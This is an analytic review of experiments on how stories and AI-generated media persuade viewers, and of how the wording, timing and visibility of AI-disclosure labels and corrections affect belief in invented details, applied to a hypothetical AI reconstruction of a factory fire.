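The result of a single experiment can depend heavily on the story it uses, so it helps to look at many experiments together. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) combined studies that compared people who had encountered a story with people who had not. Encountering a story had a correlation of 0.17 with holding beliefs consistent with it, based on 37 samples and 7,376 people, and 0.19 with holding consistent attitudes. A correlation of 0.17 corresponds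 to a difference of about a third of a standard deviation between groups of equal size. "Murder at the Mall" was unusually persuasive, since even the "fake" version had an effect of 0.59 standard deviations.

The same analysis produced mixed results on whether fiction persuades less than non-fiction. According to The Decision Lab's *Can stories change us?*, non-fiction had a significant effect on beliefs but not attitudes, while fiction had a significant effect on attitudes but not beliefs. Both influenced intentions to about the same extent. These results don't show that a fiction label protects beliefs but not attitudes, because a significant effect for one kind of story and a non-significant one for the other doesn't establish that the two effects differ. The fictional and non-fictional stories also came from different studies, and may have varied in subject, length and quality. Experiments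 that put different labels on the same text are better evidence about labels, and most of them find no difference between "fiction" and "non-fiction".

A newer synthesis, *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025), is more relevant to video. It covers 77 experiments on radio, television and film, with 24,380 participants in 12 countries. Compared with people who received no message or an unrelated one, audiences moved towards the drama's message by 0.32 standard deviations in their beliefs, 0.28 in their attitudes and 0.21 in their behaviour.

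The dramas in these experiments included feature films, television series and radio serials. Audiences presumably knew that most of these were acted, and that knowledge evidently did not prevent persuasion. It may have reduced it, but the synthesis cannot show by how much, because it did not compare each drama with a version that people took to be real. Dramas made mainly to entertain were about as persuasive as those made to educate, so a film can persuade viewers even if its maker did not intend it to.

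A film may affect people at home less than experiments suggest, since Rahmani and colleagues found larger effects in laboratory and online experiments than in the field. Some stories don't persuade at all. For example, *These Are Just Stories, Mulder* reports no narrative persuasion from fiction about conspiracies.

Video may persuade people about health more effectively than print. In *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, a meta-analysis of 25 studies, audio and video stories had a significant effect and printed ones did not. This comparison has the same weakness as the one between fiction and non-fiction, and experiments that presented the same fake news in several formats found little sign that video misleads people more. Still, labels tested on printed stories may not work equally well on film.

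### AI labels on political arguments

None of these labels mentioned AI. The largest experiment considered here with labels that did used political messages without a plot. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, asked 1,601 Americans how strongly they supported a policy, showed them an AI-written message in favour of it and asked them again. The four policies concerned geoengineering, importing drugs, paying college athletes and social media platforms' liability. The researchers chose policies on which few people have firm opinions, so that the messages would have a good chance of persuading participants.

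Some participants read that "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy" had generated the message, others read that a human policy expert had written it, and the rest saw no label. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Among people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, but the messages persuaded this group about as much as they persuaded people who saw no label. The messages were an estimated 0.11 points more persuasive with the AI label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The label also did not significantly change people's ratings of the message's accuracy or their willingness to share it.

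If nobody's opinion would have changed without a message, R is about 1, and the confidence interval gives a range of roughly 0.8 to 1.2. So the label may have removed a small part of the effect, but it is very unlikely to have removed half.

This comparison could understate the effect of knowing that AI wrote a message, because 31% of the people who saw no label already thought AI wrote it. Comparing the AI label with the human one avoids that problem. Messages labeled as AI-written were 1.04 points less persuasive than those labeled as human-written, and 1.82 points less among people who believed the label they saw, but neither difference was statistically significant. Older participants responded about 3 points less well to the AI label than to the human one.

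A more serious limitation is that the label described the AI as "expert", which may have reassured readers as much as it warned them. A plain "AI-generated" label could have had a larger effect. The data are also from July 2024, and Gallegos and colleagues expect reactions to change as people become more familiar with AI.

Other research suggests that AI labels can reduce persuasion. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes studies by Ji and Zhang in which the label "AI-written" made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this effect. However, *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a meta-analysis of 121 experiments by Huang and Wang, in which AI and human communicators influenced attitudes and behaviour equally well, but AI was less effective at changing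 what people intended to do.

### AI labels on stories

An AI label may have more effect on a story than on an argument. Gallegos and colleagues note in their 2025 preprint that they asked an AI for evidence and expert endorsements, whereas people writing persuasive messages more often use vivid images and personal stories. The researchers expect readers to penalise AI more for this more personal style, which is much closer to that of a reconstruction.

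Chu and Liu tested AI labels on stories in three experiments with more than 2,000 participants. They labelled half the stories AI-written and half human-written, regardless of who had written them. They write in The Conversation that their "one clear finding" was that stories were less appealing when labelled AI-written. According to the abstract, which Hamilton reproduces on Neuroscience News, the label also made people less absorbed in the story, more inclined to argue against it and less likely to adopt its beliefs.

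Appel, Malecki and colleagues (2025), in *I, ChatGPT*, describe an earlier study by Messingschlager and Appel that also found people were less absorbed in stories with an AI label. The difference was about 0.45 standard deviations for stories set in the present day and smaller for science fiction. But Todasco (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no consistent penalty when 254 people read 200-word stories labelled as human-written, AI-written or neither. People thought the human-labelled stories had taken much longer to write, but on average they did not rate them more highly.

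These results do not settle whether an "AI-generated" label would make the Eastmere video less persuasive. Readers may lose interest in an AI-written story because they care about the author's experience and effort. Documentary viewers have less reason to care who designed the corridor, especially if a human directed the film and it covers a real event. Making viewers less absorbed would also be a crude way to protect them from the invented details, because bored viewers also learn less about what really happened.

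### Why arguments and depicted events are different

Ignoring an AI label can be sensible when the message is an argument, so the experiment on policy messages doesn't prove that people ignore labels when they shouldn't. *Investigating conspiracy theories in the light of narrative persuasion* traces the distinction between argument and narrative back to Aristotle. An argument offers claims and supporting evidence, while a narrative connects events through time, causes and the aims of its characters. Someone reading an argument for paying college athletes can judge its reasons without knowing who wrote it, because whether they are sound doesn't depend on whether a person or a computer produced them.

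This defence is only partial, because the policy messages also contained facts that most readers could not check. The researchers had corrected the factual errors, but readers who didn't know that had some reason to distrust an AI's claims about the evidence. A small drop in persuasion would have been reasonable, and the experiment can't rule one out.

A depicted event persuades in another way, by looking like evidence. Genuine footage of an open fire door is evidence that the door was open, because the camera would have recorded something else if it had been shut. In a synthetic video, the door is open because someone asked for an open door or the software happened to generate one. If the makers had no information about the real door, the video is not evidence of whether it was open.

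Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes the difference precise:

odds after the video = odds before the video × P(video shows an open door, if the real door was open) / P(video shows an open door, if the real door was shut)

Suppose, as in the earlier made-up example, that people who have not seen the video think there is a 20% chance that someone propped the door open. The odds are then 1 to 4. Genuine footage would make the fraction on the right very large, so the viewer should become almost certain. If the makers invented the door, the two probabilities are equal and the fraction is 1. Her belief should then stay at 20%, which gives an R of 0.

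She can't tell from the words "AI-generated" that the makers invented the open door. She may assume that they did some research, and that they would show an open door 90% of the time if the real one had been open but only 30% of the time if it had been shut. The fraction is then 3, so her odds become 3 to 4 and her belief rises from 20% to about 43%. If the unlabelled video raises belief to 70%, as in the earlier example, R is (43 − 20)/(70 − 20), or 0.46. Her reasoning is sound, but her assumption about the research is wrong. The label stops her from treating the video as camera evidence, but she still trusts the film-makers. A notice that there is no record of a propped-open door would remove both reasons for believing in it.

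The experiments suggest that people treat arguments and depicted events differently, though not as differently as they should. R was close to 1 for the policy messages and probably between 0.4 and 0.8 for deepfakes with an item-level label. The comparison is rough because "expert AI model" praises the source, whereas "deepfake" implies deception. Still, the label had more effect on the deepfakes, as it should have, since it removed nearly all the evidence of the accused man's guilt.

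Many documentaries combine the two forms. A narrator in the Eastmere film might argue that blocked exits make factory fires deadlier and cite real accident figures, and a viewer would be right to accept this even if AI had written the script. But if the film then shows the propped-open door, the general argument seems to apply to this company. Although everything the narrator said was true, the conclusion that the company's managers were negligent depends on an invented detail. A viewer who learns that the door was invented should still believe what she learned about blocked exits but stop blaming the managers.

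## When should the warning come, and does it last?

The makers of the Eastmere video invented the propped-open door. They could tell viewers this before the video starts, while the door is on screen, after the video ends, or more than once. A viewer who reads the notice first can doubt the door as soon as she sees it, but she has to remember a detail that means nothing to her yet. A notice during the shot links the correction to the image but divides her attention between them. If the notice comes at the end, she knows the whole story and can see why the door matters, but she may have already used it to explain the fire, or stopped watching before the notice appears.

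Psychologists call a warning before exposure prebunking and a correction afterwards debunking. Any notice before the video is loosely a prebunk, but the term usually implies an explanation of how the material could mislead, so that people can recognise the problem when they meet it. "This video is AI-generated" is a plain notice. A prebunk might add that film-makers have to show a fire door as open or closed even when nobody knows which it was, and that viewers often go on blaming an open door after learning that someone made up that detail.

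### Explaining the problem in advance

Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang tested that kind of explanation in *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010). They gave 125 psychology students fourteen messages about a minibus accident. The fourth said the passengers were elderly people returning to a nursing home. For most of the students, the eleventh message corrected this, saying the passengers were not elderly. After fifteen minutes on an unrelated task, the students answered questions such as why it was difficult to get the passengers out of the minibus. The researchers counted the answers that relied on the passengers being elderly, for example by mentioning frailty.

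Before the story, some students read a general reminder that people do not always double-check facts before releasing them. Others read a detailed account of continued influence with two examples. A third group read no warning, but their correction added that the passengers were college hockey players returning from a victory party. In a follow-up experiment, 42 students received both the detailed warning and the correction about the hockey players.

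| What students read | References to the passengers' age (out of 20) | Approximate R |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5.06 | 1, by definition |
| Correction only | 4.04 | 0.80 |
| General reminder, then correction | 3.36 | 0.66 |
| Detailed warning, then correction | 2.12 | 0.42 |
| Correction naming the hockey players | 2.22 | 0.44 |
| Detailed warning, then correction naming the hockey players | 1.04 | 0.22 |

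These values of residual influence (R) use a baseline of zero because students in the follow-up who read about hockey players from the start never mentioned old age. The baseline may be slightly too low for people who never learned who the passengers were, since a few might have guessed they were old, in which case the true values of R are a little lower. The last value compares the 1.04 references with the 4.64 made by students in the follow-up who read the detailed warning but no correction.

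The detailed warning helped about as much as telling students that the passengers were really hockey players, which is encouraging for film-makers who have no true version to offer. Students who received the warning recalled as many facts about the accident as the others, so it did not make them cautious about everything. The general reminder did not significantly improve on the correction alone, although it did help students who remembered the correction. Of the 42 students given both the detailed warning and the passengers' true identity, 17 still referred to the passengers' age at least once.

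However, the warning seems to have helped only by preparing students for the correction. Students who read the detailed warning but no correction made 4.64 references, slightly fewer than the 5.06 made by students in the first experiment who read neither. Their continued references were reasonable, since nobody had told them that the passengers weren't elderly. Similarly, a general explanation of how reconstructions mislead would probably do little for the Eastmere viewer unless another notice told her that the makers had invented the door.

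### The same tag at three different times

To compare times fairly, researchers have to keep the warning the same and change only when it appears. Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021), in *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, did this in two experiments with 2,683 people, who rated the accuracy of 36 news headlines, half of them false. A "true" or "false" tag appeared immediately before, alongside or immediately after each headline, while a comparison group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

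Tags shown after the headlines reduced the number people misclassified by 25.3%, and tags shown alongside them reduced it by 8.6%. Tags shown before the headlines increased misclassifications by 6.6% in one experiment and reduced them by 5.7% in the other.

These percentages are a strong reason to wait until the end, but they combine true and false headlines. For false headlines alone, a tag shown afterwards lowered belief by 0.12 points on a four-point scale and a tag shown alongside lowered it by 0.08, a difference that was not statistically significant. Much of the advantage of tagging afterwards came from the true headlines, which people believed more firmly if the word "true" followed them. For a label meant only to stop viewers believing in the door, the experiments therefore give a good reason not to rely on a brief notice at the start, but no clear reason to prefer the end to the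 middle. The effects on false headlines were also all small, even though the tag explicitly labelled them "false".

Brashier and colleagues think a later tag works as feedback. People had just committed to a rating when they learned whether they were right, and a surprising answer is easier to remember. Someone watching the Eastmere video at home has not rated anything. The researchers accept that people who scroll through their feeds without judging what they see may benefit less from a tag at the end.

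The results also help explain why false information keeps its influence. Brashier and colleagues conclude that people store both the claim and the correction, and that the correction fades. They draw this conclusion because a tag at the start worked worst. It should have worked best if people refused to revise beliefs they had already formed, since they would have had nothing to revise.

In *A Comparison of Prebunking and Debunking Interventions for Implied versus Explicit Misinformation*, Tay and colleagues (2022) found that prebunking and debunking both reduced people's reliance on misinformation, but debunking was generally more effective.

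The experiments with history films seem to contradict this, because a detailed warning before the clip still worked a week later. This is probably because the warning described the error, so students could recognise it when it appeared, whereas the word "false" before an unread headline gives the reader nothing to look for. Each film clip also contained only one error, while the headline readers had to keep track of eighteen false headlines. An early notice may work well if it describes the invented details specifically enough for viewers to recognise them, and if there are few to remember.

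### Warnings after the fact, and why witnesses are a special case

The largest body of research on late warnings concerns eyewitnesses. In a typical experiment, people watch a crime or an accident, read an account of it that contains false details, and then take a memory test. A post-warning, given after they read the account, tells them that it contained or may have contained errors. *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect* (Blank and Launay, 2014) combined 25 papers in which the warning came immediately before the test.

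In the experiments that compared people with and without a warning, unwarned people accepted false details 42.3% of the time if the account had mentioned them and 17.7% of the time if it had not. With a warning, the figures were 28.5% and 19.5%. The warning reduced the effect of the misleading account from about 24.6 to 9.1 percentage points, which gives an R of about 0.37. Blank and Launay give a figure of 43%, which they get by dividing one odds ratio by another. This is not quite the share of the effect that remains, because an odds ratio of 1, rather than 0, means no effect. Dividing the logarithms of the odds ratios corrects this and gives about 0.47.

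Results varied widely, and some warnings had no effect. The most successful ones explained why the account contained errors, much as researchers do when they debrief participants after a study. After these explanations, the false details no longer had a significant effect. But just three papers used them, and their advantage over other warnings was only marginally significant in a stricter analysis.

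Higham and colleagues (2017) describe the eyewitness evidence as more consistent for warnings given before the misinformation than for those given after it. They attribute the more consistent results of advance warnings to people's ability to spot the misinformation as they first meet it. Tufts Now's *Warning Witnesses of the Possibility of Misinformation Helps Protect Their Memory Accuracy* (2020) reports on a study led by Jessica Karanian in which advance warnings reduced errors even when witnesses took repeated memory tests.

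This is the opposite of what happened with the headlines, probably because a witness already knows something about the event. If she saw a yield sign and then reads about a stop sign, an advance warning encourages her to compare the account with her own memory. The headline readers usually had no such memory, and neither does the Eastmere viewer.

Testing late warnings on people who remember the event also makes the warnings look more effective than they would be for a reconstruction. Among people who had read a false version of a detail, the warning raised the share of correct answers from 51.5% to 63.3%. These people could reject the stop sign and often still remember the yield sign, but the Eastmere viewer has no true version of the door to remember.

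Eyewitnesses also have an easier decision to make. A witness who realises that a detail came only from the misleading account can safely reject it, because she saw the real event and is tested on what she saw. The Eastmere viewer can't reject a detail just because it came from the video, since the video is also her source for the true details.

Film-makers are better placed than police to warn about specific false details, because they know, or could find out, what they invented for a reconstruction. Blank and Launay point out that police seldom know which false details a witness has heard, so they can rarely warn about a particular one.

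Smołka and Rubínová (2026), in *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, tested a warning when the original event was hard to recall. They asked people to imagine they were undercover agents and showed them four videos of surveillance missions that followed the same pattern but differed in details such as the location and the spying device. Participants then watched another agent describe the first mission with several errors. Just before the memory tests, about half of them read that people's reports can contain mistakes and that they should rely on their own memory of the first mission.

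Among the 298 people in the analysis, the warning did not increase correct answers in any test. It had no significant effect on the number of errors people repeated when they recalled the mission freely or answered open questions. It reduced errors only in a multiple-choice test, and only for false details that had not appeared in any of the missions. People accepted an average of 0.31 out of two of these errors with the warning and 0.49 without it, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations. When the false detail came from one of the other missions, the warning made almost no difference.

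Part of the problem may be that the warning was vague. Smołka and Rubínová also suggest that people found it too hard to work out which mission a detail belonged to. A viewer who watches several programmes about the same fire or similar ones could have the same difficulty. She may remember a propped-open door but not whether she saw it in the Eastmere video, a news photograph or a film about another factory.

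### A warning before and a correction after

Film-makers can warn viewers at more than one point. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tested whether a warning about AI and a later correction work better together. They used ChatGPT to produce a misleading article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and high earners benefit everyone. The study is relevant to process labels because AI produced the article, although the participants read an argument and did not watch a reconstruction.

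In the first experiment, with 603 Americans, the article influenced readers' opinions whether its byline named ChatGPT or a human author. ChatGPT's standard disclaimer that it "can make mistakes", placed after the article, made no detectable difference to this influence. A 174-word passage before the article, explaining why AI produces biased and false information, lowered people's trust in AI generally but did not make them noticeably more resistant to the article.

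In the second experiment, which had 620 participants, the article contained invented experts, statistics and quotations. The researchers wrote a longer warning that AI can fabricate these things. They also wrote a 77-word correction to follow the article, which said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and summarised the main criticisms of the theory. Some participants read the warning, some the correction and some both.

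As in the hit-and-run study, the F statistics that Spearing and colleagues report allow a rough estimate of R. The baseline is people who read a harmless article. R is 1 for people who read the misleading article labelled only with ChatGPT's name.

| Experiment | What accompanied the article | Approximate R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disclaimer afterwards | 0.90 |
| 1 | Warning about AI beforehand | 0.89 |
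| 2 | Longer warning about AI beforehand | 0.70 |
| 2 | Correction afterwards | 0.57 |
| 2 | Longer warning beforehand and correction afterwards | 0.24 |

The reduction from the longer warning alone was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference between the warning alone and the correction alone. The warning and correction together clearly did better than either alone.

The researchers' claim that the combination eliminated the article's influence is too strong. The remaining effect was not statistically significant, but a Bayesian analysis found the data only about twice as likely if there was no remaining effect as if there was one, so some influence could easily have survived.

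The effects of the two measures also appear to have added up. The warning alone removed about 30% of the article's effect and the correction alone about 43%, a total of 73%, while the two together removed about 76%. There is therefore little sign that the warning strengthened the correction, as the minibus experiment might have led one to expect. There is still good reason to use both, because together they removed more of the effect than either did alone.

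For the Eastmere video, this would mean opening with a short explanation that AI reconstructions fill gaps with guesses and ending with a list of the guesses. Such a list might do better than the correction in the experiment, which did not address each misleading argument. The experiment does not show whether the benefit would last, because participants gave their opinions after only about a minute on a word puzzle.

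### When the message outlasts the reason to doubt it

A message can become more persuasive over time if people forget why they doubted it. This "sleeper effect" requires a memorable message and a "discounting cue", such as a notice that the source is unreliable. People must either forget the cue sooner than the message or stop connecting the two. A vivid AI reconstruction of a propped-open door, with a one-line disclosure label beside it, seems to fit this description closely.

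In an absolute sleeper effect, belief in the message rises over time. In a relative sleeper effect, belief falls, but more slowly than it does among people who never had a reason to doubt the message. A relative effect is enough to make R rise. In the earlier made-up example, average belief in the door was 20 without the video, 70 with the unlabelled video and 45 with the labelled one, so R was 0.5. Suppose that six weeks later the unlabelled group has dropped to 50 and the labelled group to 44, while the no-video group is still at 20. Average belief has fallen in both video groups, but R has risen to 24/30, or 0.8, because the label now lowers belief by only 6 points instead of 25.

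Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, tested for an absolute sleeper effect in fiction. Their 81 participants in Cologne read either an unrelated story or a kidnapping story that contained true and false claims about everyday topics. The kidnapping story was much like the one Rapp and colleagues used in their experiments. Half rated their beliefs immediately and half about two weeks later.

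The false claims moved readers' beliefs away from the truth by 0.34 points on a nine-point scale immediately after reading, and by 0.61 points after two weeks. Readers also became less certain of their beliefs at first, but their certainty was close to normal two weeks later. This is worrying because it suggests that people may hold a false belief more strongly once their initial doubts have gone.

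The evidence for an increase is weaker than these averages suggest. Different people took the immediate and delayed tests, with only 29 readers of the kidnapping story in each group. Judging by the standard errors, the rise from 0.34 to 0.61 could easily be due to chance. The change in certainty over time was not statistically significant either. The gap between the effects of false and true claims did grow significantly, partly because readers who had met true claims agreed with the truth slightly more after two weeks. The experiment gives good evidence that the influence of false claims in fiction can last for two weeks, but only suggestive evidence that it grows.

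It is also unclear whether the story's fictional status affected the result. Appel and Richter acknowledge that they did not test whether readers doubted the story because it was fiction and later forgot that it was. Testing this would have required another group who read the same story as fact. If false claims gained as much influence in that group, the increase could not be due to people forgetting a fiction label.

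Studies of false headlines include the warnings that this experiment lacked. Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021) examined how such warnings fade, using two sessions about two weeks apart. Their *Online Supplemental Materials* describe a preparatory reanalysis of data from an earlier experiment by Pennycook, Cannon and Rand. In that experiment, warnings at first modestly reduced belief in false headlines, mainly those that suited the reader's politics. A week later, belief did not differ between people who had seen a warning and people who had not, so R had apparently risen to 1.

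Grady, Ditto and Loftus suspected a sleeper effect that would be strongest for headlines that suited people's politics, because people had wanted to believe those before they saw the warning. The averages followed this pattern, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.19), and only about 500 people returned for the second session.

Brashier and colleagues did find that tags still had some effect after a week. Their study was about five times as large, so it could detect small differences that the earlier one would have missed. Together, the results suggest that a brief label on a headline has little or no effect after a week. The detail-level warnings on history films kept much more of their effect over the same period. But neither result shows how well a label on a reconstruction works after a month or a year.

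If labels lose their effect because people stop thinking of them, a reminder could restore it. Appel and Richter suggest that the sleeper effect might disappear if researchers reminded people where a claim came from before asking about it. The eyewitness research also supports late reminders. Some experiments left days or weeks between the misleading account and the test, and Blank and Launay found no clear sign that warnings worked less well after these delays, though the warnings themselves were always recent. Film-makers can't remind a viewer who discusses the Eastmere fire a month later, but a website can show the notice every time someone replays the clip, and a teacher can repeat it before a class discussion.

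An experiment could also show whether viewers have forgotten the label or remember it but don't use it. A month after showing people the labelled video, researchers could ask them all why the fire spread, without mentioning the label again. Half would first be asked where they had learned about the fire. If that half blamed the door less often than the others, they must still have remembered the label. If asking about the source made no difference, viewers would probably need to hear again that the makers had invented the door.

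## Which wording, placement and level of detail work best?

The notice on the Eastmere video could be two words in a corner or a full-screen list of everything the makers invented. Most researchers who study AI labels have compared short labels on still images, so there is more evidence about wording than about placement or detail. But wording seems to matter less than whether people see the label and whether it specifies which details are invented.

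### "AI-generated", "manipulated" or "could mislead"?

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments on wording, reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*. They showed each of 7,579 Americans one social media post containing an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had flagged as misleading. One post claimed that Donald Trump had confronted police officers during an arrest in New York, and another that Joe Biden had converted to Buddhism. If a post had a label, it appeared in a small banner below the image. After answering some unrelated questions, people rated how strongly they believed the post's main claim.

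The first experiment, with 3,223 people, compared four labels with no label. "AI-Generated", a process label, lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations. Two harm labels lowered it further: "Manipulated" by 0.27, and "False", which mentioned a review by independent fact-checkers, by 0.23. Only "Manipulated" did significantly better than "AI-Generated".

In the second experiment, with 4,356 people, the researchers varied two parts of the label separately. The label could say that AI had generated the image, that someone had edited or digitally altered it, or nothing about how it was made. It could also warn that the image "could mislead people". The label that combined AI origin with this warning lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations, the largest reduction in either experiment.

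Combining the two parts of the label lowered belief by no more than the sum of their separate effects. The published averages imply that stating AI origin alone lowered belief by about 0.23 standard deviations, the warning alone by about 0.21, and both together by about 0.34, which is 0.10 less than the sum. That shortfall could be due to chance, but there is no sign that either part strengthened the other. Perhaps many people who read "AI-generated" under a picture of Trump fighting the police already conclude that the fight never happened, so the warning adds little.

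These figures also weaken the case for harm labels over process labels. In the first experiment, "Manipulated" had about twice the effect of "AI-Generated", but in the second, the AI disclosure alone worked about as well as the warning alone. Using both is probably better than using either one, and adds only a few words.

These experiments show which labels worked better, but we can't calculate residual influence (R) from them because every participant saw a post. If an unlabelled post raised belief by half a standard deviation, the combined label would leave an R of about 0.32. If it raised belief by a full standard deviation, R would be 0.66.

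It is also unclear how well the results apply to reconstructions. Fact-checkers had found these posts misleading, so it was a good inference that an event shown in an AI-made picture never happened. The same inference would be wrong for the Eastmere video, because the fire did happen. Viewers who know about the fire may not make that inference, in which case the label "AI-generated" could have even less effect on their belief in the door.

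A label's wording can also wrongly suggest that the film-makers meant to mislead viewers. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes research in which people correctly associated "AI Generated" with AI but thought "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" implied an intention to mislead. "Could mislead" seems fairer to someone who made a reconstruction in good faith, because it describes the video's possible effect without implying a motive.

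The same paper describes an experiment in which Gamage and colleagues tested ten label designs that differed in tone, colour and icons, position, and amount of detail. Every design made people think the content was AI-generated or edited, but people trusted some labels more than others. People who accept that a label refers to AI can still misunderstand it. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of platform labels under EU law, cites other design research that found people were confused about what AI labels mean.

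### Does it matter who issues the label?

Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2025), in *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation*, tested three sources of labels on 1,018 Dutch adults. They used ten AI-generated images, such as one of the Frisian Islands under water, with false captions about climate change or immigration. A label could say "Made with AI", attribute the warning to independent fact-checkers, or present it as a community note written by platform users. The rest of the text was nearly the same on all three labels, stating that AI had created the photo and that the post's claim was misleading, so the experiment compared sources rather than wordings.

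On a seven-point scale, average agreement with the false claim was 3.07 without a label, 2.84 with the AI label, 2.76 with the fact-check label and 2.69 with the community note. These differences were not statistically significant, and Weikmann and colleagues conclude that labels were ineffective across the two topics combined.

That conclusion is too strong. Their test looked for any difference among four groups, so it was poor at detecting an effect that all three labels share. Comparing everyone who saw a label with everyone who did not gives a reduction of about 0.16 standard deviations. If the groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval runs from just above zero to about 0.30, which includes the average reductions of 0.21 and 0.25 that Wittenberg and colleagues found across their labels.

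A label's source may matter more for some topics. For the immigration posts, the community note lowered agreement from 3.31 to 2.56 (0.37 standard deviations). It also reduced the images' credibility most among people with strong anti-immigration views. But the note did not do significantly better than the other two labels, so this is only weak evidence that some people prefer corrections from other users to those from an institution.

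A label on a reconstruction would usually come from the film-makers, a source this experiment did not include. Viewers have good reason to believe film-makers who admit to inventing a detail, because film-makers know what they invented and gain little from a false confession.

### How many people notice?

A label may not change people's answers even when they have seen it. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults a real news article about protests in California. The article came with either a press agency's photograph or a close AI-generated imitation of it, with or without a line of text naming the picture's source. For the AI picture, this line read "AI-generated image (created using OpenAI's DALL·E)".

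People spent an average of more than a minute and a half on the page, then decided whether they wanted the publisher's newsletter. The researchers then asked whether the image was AI-generated. Among people who had seen the AI picture, 45.8% said yes without a label and 51.6% said yes with one, so almost half of those whose page had the label got it wrong.

Many of the correct answers were probably guesses. If people who missed the label answered as the unlabelled group did, and everyone who registered it said yes, then the share who registered it was (51.6 − 45.8)/(100 − 45.8), or about 11%. More people may have seen the label but forgotten or disbelieved it by the time they answered.

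The same calculation works for an experiment by the research company MediaScience on video advertisements. It tested four labels on 900 Americans, according to Marketing Dive. ContentGrip's *AI disclosure labels show no downside in ad metrics, MediaScience study finds* gives the figures for how many people identified the advertisement as AI-generated.

| Label | Said it was AI-generated, no label | Said it was AI-generated, with label | Estimated share who registered the label |
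|---|---|---|---|
| Line under a news picture | 45.8% | 51.6% | 11% |
| Text throughout an advertisement | 36% | 49% | 20% |
| Text in the first three seconds | 36% | 46% | 16% |
| Text in seconds four to six | 36% | 40% | 6% |
| Icon throughout | 36% | 38% | 3% |

With perhaps 180 people in each advertising group, the differences between the text labels could easily be due to chance. MediaScience also has a commercial interest, because it owns an AI video platform that took part in the study. Even so, the icon's poor result is a reason to be cautious about icons, especially since 42% of respondents in TV Technology's *Study* preferred the icon to the other labels.

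The deepfake experiments made labels much easier to notice, because people read the warning on its own before the video began. Wittenberg and colleagues used a more realistic banner, and some of their participants said they had missed it at first. Weikmann and colleagues kept each post on screen for at least twelve seconds, which is longer than many people would look at it in a feed.

The difference matters because a label can only help the people who register it. If a share s of viewers register a label, and residual influence among them is r, then residual influence among all viewers is:

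R = 1 − s(1 − r)

The label in the hit-and-run experiments had an R of about 0.7, so it removed about 30% of the video's effect. If only 20% of viewers had read it, it would have removed 6%, leaving an R of 0.94. Doubling its effect on those who read it would raise the reduction to 12%, while getting 80% of viewers to read the original version would raise it to 24%. For a small label in the corner of a screen, getting more people to notice it is therefore likely to achieve more than rewording it.

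A label also takes attention from the picture. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, recorded the eye movements and brain activity of 30 people as they looked at faces with and without labels such as "Made with AI". The labels drew attention early, and people looked at labelled faces in more but shorter glances, without spending longer on them overall. Someone watching the Eastmere video may miss the corridor while she reads the label, because she can't return to the image as she could with a photograph.

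A notice that fills the screen before or after the video avoids this conflict. For images, Wittenberg and colleagues suggest a similar screen that covers the picture until the viewer has seen the warning, though they note that such screens have drawbacks.

Some platforms put labels where people are much less likely to see them. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) reports that Meta's labels are often invisible until users expand the text of a post. According to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), YouTube puts the label in the expanded description for most videos, and a more prominent one on the video itself for sensitive topics such as health, news and elections. YouTube might not count a fire from 1974 as news, so a viewer could watch the whole Eastmere video without seeing a label.

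### Can viewers find the invention themselves?

People who know that a fake is present seldom identify it correctly. Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, showed 1,093 people in Britain a genuine interview with the actor Tom Cruise and then five short clips. For some participants, one clip was a high-quality deepfake. Without a warning, 32.9% of those who saw the deepfake noticed something out of the ordinary, compared with 34.1% of those who saw only genuine clips.

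Another group was told what deepfakes are and that at least one of the five clips was fake. Only 21.6% selected the deepfake and no other clip. Choosing one clip at random would be right 20% of the time, but this is a rough comparison because nearly half of the group chose more than one. People who were confident in their ability to detect deepfakes did no better than the rest.

With an "AI-generated" label, the Eastmere viewer faces a similar task on a smaller scale. She knows that the video may contain inventions, but has to work out which details are invented. This is harder in one respect than spotting a deepfake among genuine clips, because the deepfake may have flaws that the genuine clips lack. In the Eastmere video, the same software produced the calendar with the correct date and the door with the invented crate, so nothing in the picture shows which detail is invented.

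A label may even lead a viewer to look for the wrong thing. In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 40 people watching real and AI-generated videos. Where people looked depended more on whether they thought a video was real than on whether it was. The researchers conclude that knowing a video might be AI-generated can lead people to search for anomalies instead of watching passively. A viewer searching for visual errors, such as extra fingers on the workers' hands, is unlikely to consider whether a detail such as a door appears in the inspector's report.

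Teaching people what to look for helps a little. Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu (2025), in *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*, asked 1,012 Americans to rate 20 real headlines with real photographs and 20 false ones with AI-generated images. One group first read tips about AI images, such as looking for abnormal details and incoherent text, another read general advice about false information, and a third read no tips.

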